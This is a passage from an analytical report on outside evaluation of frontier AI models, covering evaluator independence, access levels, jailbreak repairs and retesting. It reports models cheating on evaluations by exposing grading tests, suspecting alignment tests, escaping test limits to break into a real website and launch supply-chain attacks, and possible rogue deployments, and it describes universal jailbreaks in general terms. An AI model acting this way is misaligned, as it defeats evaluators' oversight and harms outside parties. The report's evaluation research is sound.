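SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, is one of a small number of outside evaluators, organizations that test models developed by others. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how much AI agents can do without help and whether people could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

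None of these four belongs to an AI company, so they come closer to the Ware task force's standard than a company's own red team does. But they usually need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer attaches conditions.

### Who pays the evaluators

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or model credits, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct pressure. An assessor may still hope for another contract, like the laboratories that vendors pay for Common Criteria evaluations.

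METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text companies use to measure model use. A company could stop supplying them, but METR could afford to buy a good deal of access to released models.

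Apollo's finances are less clear. OpenAI does not name the assessors who accept payment, and a published figure for Apollo's income from AI companies is hard to find.

The two government bodies get their money from taxpayers, so they have no fees to lose, but their priorities can change when the government's do. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that CAISI received a narrower, national security mandate in 2025. Its tasks now include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, so it is in the kind of civilian agency where Walker considered placing the Orange Book's evaluators.

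The evaluators also have ties to one another. UK AISI is one of METR's funders as well as its partner. If the two reach the same conclusion about a model, that may be partly because they share methods and ideas about where the dangers are.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and in November 2025 the company published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt lets assessors publish research if it is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes anything the assessors produced with a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

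If testers found a serious danger and OpenAI cancelled the release because of it, that clause would prevent the testers from publishing the finding without OpenAI's permission, even if other developers were about to make the same mistake. A separate excerpt ends secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpts are only illustrations, and they make the contract's own terms confidential, so outsiders cannot check which clauses apply to which evaluator.

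OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check facts. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But it also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

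These terms are still more open than those of the 1970s, when Weissman wanted testers to keep everything proprietary. The informal understanding seems to have held. A result that threatened a launch would test it harder, but a public example is difficult to find.

CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers, but the full texts of these agreements, and of UK AISI's, are hard to find. The table compares the four evaluators on the first four questions of independence.

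| Evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and, for a small part, governments; companies give free tokens | METR chooses its tasks; the company chooses what to share | Raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards, for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI must approve |
| Apollo Research | Unclear; OpenAI offers payment | Apollo runs its own tests for scheming | Raw reasoning from OpenAI models since GPT-5 | OpenAI must approve |
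| UK AISI | UK government | Mostly UK AISI | Models with some safeguards off; details of safeguards | Terms unclear |
| CAISI | US government | Its mandate and voluntary agreements | Several versions of safeguards, with details | Terms unclear |

The fifth question is who judges the repair, and the developer usually makes the final decision. In 2025 OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, to review how it had tested gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The reviewers made recommendations over several weeks, and OpenAI decided which to adopt, though it published its reasons for rejecting the others.

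### Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and UK AISI each had access to it for less than a week before release. The model seldom deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. A few days is little time to design new tests that a model will not recognise as tests.

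Apollo had better evidence on this point in 2026, when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or train the ability out of it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on two sets of questions and 99.6 percent on another task, so it showed almost no sign of sandbagging.

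Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The traces contained moderate or strong signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested in 52 percent of the sandbagging samples, compared with 0 percent of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have seen a nearly perfect result. With the traces, Apollo had to consider that the model might act differently when it did not suspect a test. OpenAI does not state in its account how long Apollo had for the testing.

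METR evaluated the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, with access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to using Codex, its coding agent. METR does not say how many days it had for the evaluation.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It could not get a reliable estimate because the result depended on how it counted attempts to cheat, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in a practice submission to reveal the tests METR would use for grading. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

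| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a sensible use of the available evidence, but METR's most important conclusion therefore rested partly on the developer's own measurements.

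METR focused more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment. It took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed the misconduct and reported it to METR. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that evaluators cannot tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether this has happened, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

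### How OpenAI influences the tests

OpenAI describes most outside evaluations as open-ended, with evaluators using their own methods. But it asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that worked on all of those requests.

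OpenAI's Codex request is reasonable because an evaluator who uses poor software will underestimate a model. The amount of computing matters too. In one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A baseline also leaves evaluators free to add their own methods. A fixed list of harmful requests, however, lets a tester learn whether the safeguards stop the misuse OpenAI had in mind, but not whether OpenAI overlooked another kind.

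### What each level of access can support

European rules require that outside evaluators have "appropriate" access but do not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions, read raw reasoning, switch off filters, use a version that never refuses | Basic facts about training and the company's tests; details of safeguards | 20 business days |
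| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also the company's test methods in detail | 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change its internal calculations | Also full internal reports, test transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

An invented example shows why the levels matter. A company says its model is bad at hacking because it completes only 5 of 100 hacking tasks.

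With AL1, evaluators can repeat the tasks on a version that never refuses. If it completes 60, they can conclude that the low score came from the safeguards and that the model can hack. If it still completes only 5, they can conclude only that their prompts did not draw out more, not that the model lacks the ability, because someone else might write better prompts.

With AL2, evaluators can briefly train the model on their own hacking examples. If its score jumped to 60, that would suggest that the model had the ability all along and that an attacker who could train it might bring that ability out. A score that stayed near 5 would be much better evidence of a real limit than failed prompts, but it could also mean that the model is sandbagging or responds only to a secret trigger that the examples did not contain.

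With AL3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is holding back and check the company's claims against its full records. They could then be more confident that the low score reflects a real lack of ability. They still could not prove that the model has no hidden trigger, since examining its internal calculations is another kind of search. Schell had the same difficulty with trap doors in operating systems.

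AL2 also makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who collect 100 answers have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^100), and they need about 3,000 answers to raise that chance to 95 percent. If they can see the model's probabilities for each word, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only for the wording they thought to check.

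Evaluators have often had less than AL1. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell far short of 20 business days. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 15 weekdays, from the day it got access through the day it delivered its final report. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box, although it included the raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a model its developer kept private. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

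They thought that companies could already offer AL2 without much risk. They also warned that one kind of access rarely replaces another. For example, a full description of the training data will not expose a trap door that only examining the model's internal calculations could reveal.

### Examining companies from the inside

Some outside evaluators now examine more than a single model about to go on sale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how their staff used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

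An ordinary pre-release test would not have covered this danger, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. The companies still controlled part of the evidence. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's summary of the project, explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence for release.

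Evaluators can also check a company's own account of its risks. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR promised to publish an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. Under a similar arrangement with Honeywell, Karger and Schell could have corrected the company's press notice about Multics at once.

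In October 2026 METR published gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Two outside researchers had found them during three weeks of testing with deep access. Such access is still voluntary, and the company can limit it. For another investigation of its agents that year, OpenAI first planned to have METR on its premises for two days, then invited METR back twice after the original data proved too limited.

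### Developers' limits and the security risks of access

Companies give two main reasons for restricting outside evaluators: they know their own systems better, and sharing information is risky. Both appear in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies. The report accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's results, test its claims by other methods and supply missing expertise. But it says that outside assessments supplement internal ones rather than replace them, and that assessors should receive only the information they need.

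Hardly anyone proposes abolishing internal tests, so the disagreement is over who decides what is necessary. The Forum lets developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. It even lets a company's own employees do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check, which the Ware task force would have rejected.

Hurel and colleagues examined the security risks in more detail for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. The RUSI report lists the ways access could help someone steal a model, reconstruct how it works, tamper with it or get round its safeguards, and rates those dangers for each type of access.

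Letting evaluators change a model's internals is the most dangerous form of access, since an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor. Letting them ask the model questions is among the safest, but someone who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model on the answers. An evaluator's login details can also be leaked or stolen.

These ratings are informed guesses. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, admit that some of the threats are hypothetical, and take most of their examples from fields other than model evaluation. The most relevant case began in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the whole model then ended up on a public file-sharing network.

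Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its public computer systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. METR limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by code names (METR, 2026).

Despite the dangers it lists, RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* urges companies not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation. It recommends precautions such as passwords that expire, records of what evaluators do, and sealed computers from which nobody can copy the model.

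This analysis supports the companies' caution about handing over a model's internals. It gives much less reason to limit an evaluator to five days instead of 20, because the same precautions would work for the longer period. Charnock and colleagues point to more ordinary obstacles, such as launch dates and the staff time needed to supervise a long evaluation.

The proposed levels do not yet provide the common language that both groups want. Hurel and colleagues adopted them but put raw reasoning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it at AL1. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore give evaluators the model's reasoning or withhold it, depending on which report it followed.

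### Two tests that reached the public internet

In July 2026 outside testing caused a different kind of security problem. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in a statement of 4 August.

On 25 July UK AISI began a test in which AI agents had to break into simulated networks. It switched off filters that would have blocked hacking, and it gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It did not explain what else they could use the internet for. Agents went beyond the intended limits in 19 cases, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

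In one of the two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it affected anyone. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. OpenAI had taken much longer to report the Medicare breach.

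The second incident did affect an outsider. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test and they did. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website. A model broke into the site through a basic weakness, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found login details and used them.

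The RUSI report had largely set aside both kinds of problem two months earlier. It left out government evaluators such as UK AISI and focused on people who might misuse access rather than models that might misbehave. Karger and Schell's typing errors crashed the machine they were testing, but a modern agent can damage systems unrelated to the test.

That August, some reports said OpenAI had tightened its conditions for outside testers. In its own statement, OpenAI promised only to review its approach in the coming weeks. The review would cover how it agrees on scope, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should isolate and monitor models and report incidents.

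Stricter isolation would be a reasonable response, particularly to Irregular's mistake. Refusing to lower safeguards would have a bigger drawback, because evaluators would learn how well the filters worked but not what the model could do without them. The review also gives OpenAI a chance to settle such rules before a test begins, when both sides can still discuss which risks are worth taking.

### Tests that need no permission

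Evaluators can avoid a developer's conditions by waiting until a model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Researchers can also test companies' private models by buying access to them, much as the Air Force bought time on MIT's Multics machine. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker includes Gray Swan's own measurements of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

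| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which is too large a difference to dismiss as chance unless Gray Swan ran very few tests. The rates also differ between two models from the same company. A buyer can compare these results directly, whereas developers' system cards often use different tests.

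Smaller differences are harder to interpret. If every scenario had the same number of runs, each would account for 4 percent of the total. Claude Fable 5.2 could then have reached almost all of its 4.1 percent cheating rate by cheating every time in one scenario, or it could have cheated occasionally in many. A company would need a different fix in each case.

The rates also depend on what counts as cheating and on how reliably testers detect it. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the task's scope. It used another AI model to search its test records, and because that model may miss cases, it treats the resulting rates as lower limits. METR found an unusually high rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gray Swan found a very low one in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have improved its models between the two, but the groups also set different tasks, so the difference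 between their figures does not measure any improvement.

Testing a public model also means that results arrive after customers have started using it, and the model's safeguards may hide abilities that an attacker could later uncover. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast customers can send requests may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. Gray Swan's method is better for learning how a product behaves in ordinary use than for finding the worst it could do.

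Gray Swan doesn't need a developer's approval, but it may still have commercial reasons to please or criticise one. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a red-teaming challenge it ran with UK AISI and a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 frontier models. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to test o3-mini in early 2025, according to the model's system card. OpenAI's newest model did best on the tracker, but this work does not show that Gray Swan favoured the company. To judge the ranking, readers would need to know which of the ranked companies pay Gray Swan, and a current list is hard to find. METR's policy is to disclose, in the relevant report, any conflict of interest it cannot remove, and Gray Swan could do the same beside each score.

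## How flaws found in AI models are repaired and rechecked

An evaluator who finds a flaw in a frontier model usually reports it to the developer, who decides what to change. Honeywell could close a hole in Multics by rewriting the faulty instructions, but an AI developer can seldom do the same, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no single number contains the rule that failed. The developer therefore has to change the behaviour indirectly and then check whether the change worked.

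### Four kinds of repair

The developer can collect examples of the attack, pair each with the answer the model should have given, and train the model further until it gives those answers. But the model may learn to recognise the examples rather than the harmful purpose they share, so someone with the same purpose may still succeed by using different wording.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks what users send or what the main model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes filters that also monitor the model's internal activity while it composes an answer. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer is paused until a second check determines whether it is harmful. But classifiers learn from examples too, so they can also miss unfamiliar attacks. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's filters caught 94.8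 percent of the biological ones and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones.

Developers can also change the instructions that they place before a conversation. OpenAI puts its rules on when a model must ask the user for confirmation in these instructions, partly because it can update them quickly. But models do not always follow instructions. OpenAI had used extra cautionary instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally well on a combined measure of finishing the task and preserving the data.

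Finally, a developer can restrict who may use an ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that required a working demonstration of a security flaw under its normal safeguards, and 92 percent under the safeguards for approved defenders. Anthropic combines restriction with a filter. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both keep the ability, so anyone who steals an approved account or gets past the filter may be able to use it.

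Most developers combine several of these repairs. If two of them each miss 10 percent of attacks, only 1 percent of attacks get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent do when they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

### What the US and UK institutes reported in 2025

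On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products.

That July CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. SDC's testers had combined three harmless flaws in VM/370 in much the same way.

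OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, probably because they were in conventional software, which engineers can locate and correct. OpenAI does not report whether it also made the model more resistant to the other half of the attack, or whether CAISI tried again. A proper retest would have taken several attempts, because an attack that works half the time can fail once by chance even if nothing has been repaired. The probability that it fails five times in a row is about 3 percent (0.5^5).

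UK AISI's work with OpenAI included retesting from the start. Beginning in May 2025, its experts attacked the safeguards meant to prevent ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the experts attacked again, with meetings about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. The experts sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further. Others led it to change the product's settings, because harmful material could pass through without triggering any check, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

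UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and argued that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. That is plausible, although a determined attacker may have more than one account.

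Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4. CAISI and AISI attacked several versions, before and after release, and could see the score a classifier gave each attempt. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to try to remove the whole class of weakness.

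This redesign is close to what Schell had asked of computer makers, who preferred to patch. But Anthropic does not say how long it took or how well it withstood the institutes' attacks, so readers cannot tell whether that class of weakness is gone.

Both accounts come from the companies that had to make the repairs. UK AISI and NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, welcomed the accounts and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. The institutes would probably have objected to a serious error, but the companies chose which repairs to describe, and neither had to report one that failed.

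### New jailbreaks after each repair

In spring 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. It developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version fixed the flaw.

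UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of the rules the monitor applied. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. When the model launched in July, UK AISI still expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

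This is the clearest public case of repairs that dealt with the reported examples but left the class of flaw in place. It also gave an outsider the best chance to notice the remaining flaw, because the same team returned after OpenAI's changes.

OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

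| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards caused the later drop. The final zero is a good result, but it applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about.

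OpenAI checked its repairs more widely before it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. When it retried old cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks, none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. It also searched for new methods and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added further repairs for these and said it was still testing them.

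The variations are an important addition to the usual retest because they show whether a repair also stops closely related attacks. But the new jailbreaks show that Astra's safeguards still had other weaknesses. Four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI does not list UK AISI among the outside testers of Astra's misuse safeguards, so the public cannot compare UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 to a later round of testing by the same team.

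### Testing whether a repair generalises

One way to test a repair is to try attacks from a source not used in training. OpenAI did this with half the prompts in each category of its fixed jailbreak tests. If Astra had learned to resist only the methods of the attackers it trained against, it should have done badly on that half.

OpenAI published combined scores for the two halves, but these still limit what each model could have scored on the unfamiliar attacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity prompts. Even if it refused every familiar prompt, it must have refused at least 83 percent of the unfamiliar ones, because the average of 100 and 83 is 91.5. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the unfamiliar half can be at most twice its combined score.

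| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, all prompts | Astra, all prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest possible on unfamiliar half | Astra, lowest possible on unfamiliar half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 11.6% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 20.6% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 83.0% |

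In biology and moderate violence, Astra must have improved a great deal against the unfamiliar attacker. For severe violence and cybersecurity, the published scores could also come from a model that improved only against familiar attacks. That is unlikely, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the scores for the two halves separately.

The comparison also favours Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat its predecessors. OpenAI therefore ran another test in which attackers conversed with the model and adapted their strategy to its answers. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. The two tests are good evidence that adversarial training can teach a model more than how to resist a list of known attacks, at least when the same company designs both the training and the test.

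Evidence on another repair is less encouraging. In the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training, then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

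On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, UK AISI published results from its own simulations. Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it depends on, more often than previous OpenAI models had. The two tests set different tasks, so both results can be right. If they are, the training stopped the behaviour in situations resembling the original incident but didn't stop a related behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI had added a caution to its system card on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

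### How far the comparison with operating systems holds

Anyone who read the code of the Michigan Terminal System could see why the students' main attack worked and which step to change. Researchers can examine an AI model's internal activity, which OpenAI's newer filters use, but they usually cannot identify the part that caused a harmful answer and correct only that part. Internal patterns also differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain these filters for each new one.

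Retesting a repaired model is also harder than retesting a repaired operating system. Repeating an attack on an operating system will often produce the same result every time, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If an attack succeeded 10 percent of the time before a repair, it must fail 29 times in a row before testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate has fallen at all, because 0.9^29 is just under 5 percent. Testers need many more trials to show that the rate has fallen close to zero.

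A repair can also change other behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI's scores for its last few models on biology questions, measured without outside filters, show that safety and usefulness can move in opposite directions.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe answers to requests with both harmful and legitimate uses | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
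| Harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 but was slightly less safe. Astra was much safer but refused harmless requests a little more often. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place and found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.7 percent with Astra. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.2 percent to 82.9 percent. OpenAI warned that the extra checks might also interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

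Repairs to conventional computer systems can also have side effects. Honeywell's new machine closed one set of holes in Multics and opened another. But an engineer who changes a routine can look up which programs call it, while nobody can list all the answers that will change when further training adjusts a model. The developer therefore has to run its other tests again, and these may not cover every answer that changed.

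The biggest difference is that no security kernel, Schell's alternative to patching, exists for the AI model itself. A security kernel needs an exact rule to enforce and a core small enough to verify, and developers have neither. "Do not help anyone make a biological weapon" is not an exact rule, because the same fact about a virus may be used in a vaccine laboratory or in a weapons plan, and a model often cannot distinguish the two uses.

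Developers can try to remove the cause of a danger by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. UK AISI assessed this approach in October 2026 for protein models that anyone can download. It found that filtering was effective and selective, but that further training might undo the protection.

Engineers can build something closer to a kernel around the model. Ordinary software can control which files an agent may open and which websites it may reach, whatever the model tries to do. Engineers can read that software, correct it and keep it small. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were in this outer layer, and OpenAI fixed them in a day. Such controls can limit what an agent does to a computer, but they do little when the danger is the information in an answer.

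In one respect, AI models are easier to repair than the systems of the 1970s. Most leading companies run their models on their own servers, so a change can reach all customers at once without their having to install it. Known flaws in Pentagon systems, by contrast, sometimes stayed open for years. The company can also watch for repeated attacks and close the attackers' accounts. It loses these advantages if it lets people download the model, because it can't recall or update their copies.

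### Whether rising effort counts as progress

Even if flaws will always remain, repairs are arguably worthwhile because each new flaw takes longer to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) supports this view. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, though they still got round the safeguards of every system they tested.

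That increase is progress against the many people who would give up after ten minutes. It is also a measurement that Schell's account of the GCOS tests did not include.

Extra effort matters more when an attacker has to succeed repeatedly. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack would require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange had an independent 95 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker would get through 50 in a row only about 8 percent of the time. A universal jailbreak weakens this argument because an attacker can reuse it without redesigning it, so OpenAI concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks.

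The newest figures do not show another large increase. UK AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5, and often only hours for GPT-5.6. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the testers may have had different access and targets. GPT-5.6's safeguards could have improved considerably while UK AISI's better view of them made its work easier.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much the conditions of a test matter. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under the same conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. FAR.AI published these results in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI reported UK AISI's repeated success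 against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's safeguards may well have been strong enough to stop FAR.AI's simulated attacker but not government experts who could see how they worked.

The easily broken models on the leaderboard also limit what one company's repairs can achieve. An attacker who cannot break GPT-5.6 Sol can turn to a model that costs under $300 to break. Repairing GPT-5.6 Sol then protects the public only from harm that it could have done and the other model could not.

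Another weakness of measuring safeguards in hours of expert work is that the hours reflect the effort needed to find a jailbreak, not to use one. An expert may spend a week on a universal jailbreak that other people can copy in a minute. Automation may also reduce the effort of finding one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that government testers had built a system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes a person seven hours to break might take such a system much less time or money.

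So rising effort is good evidence of progress when the testers, their access and their targets stay the same, and weak evidence otherwise. Developers have begun to define some of these terms. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale and a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. With such a list, an outside tester can tell whether a repair has failed or the developer never intended to block the request.

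## Legal protection for testers and required outside evaluation

Most of the evaluators described so far had the developer's permission, and the rest tested models that anyone could buy or download. A customer who attacks a model is in a weaker legal position than the Air Force was when it bought time on MIT's Multics machine, because the Air Force's contract stated that the purpose was security testing. AI companies usually require customers to accept terms that forbid such attacks. Customers who break these terms may lose their accounts or be sued, even if the company later fixes the flaw they found.

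### Researchers who test without an invitation

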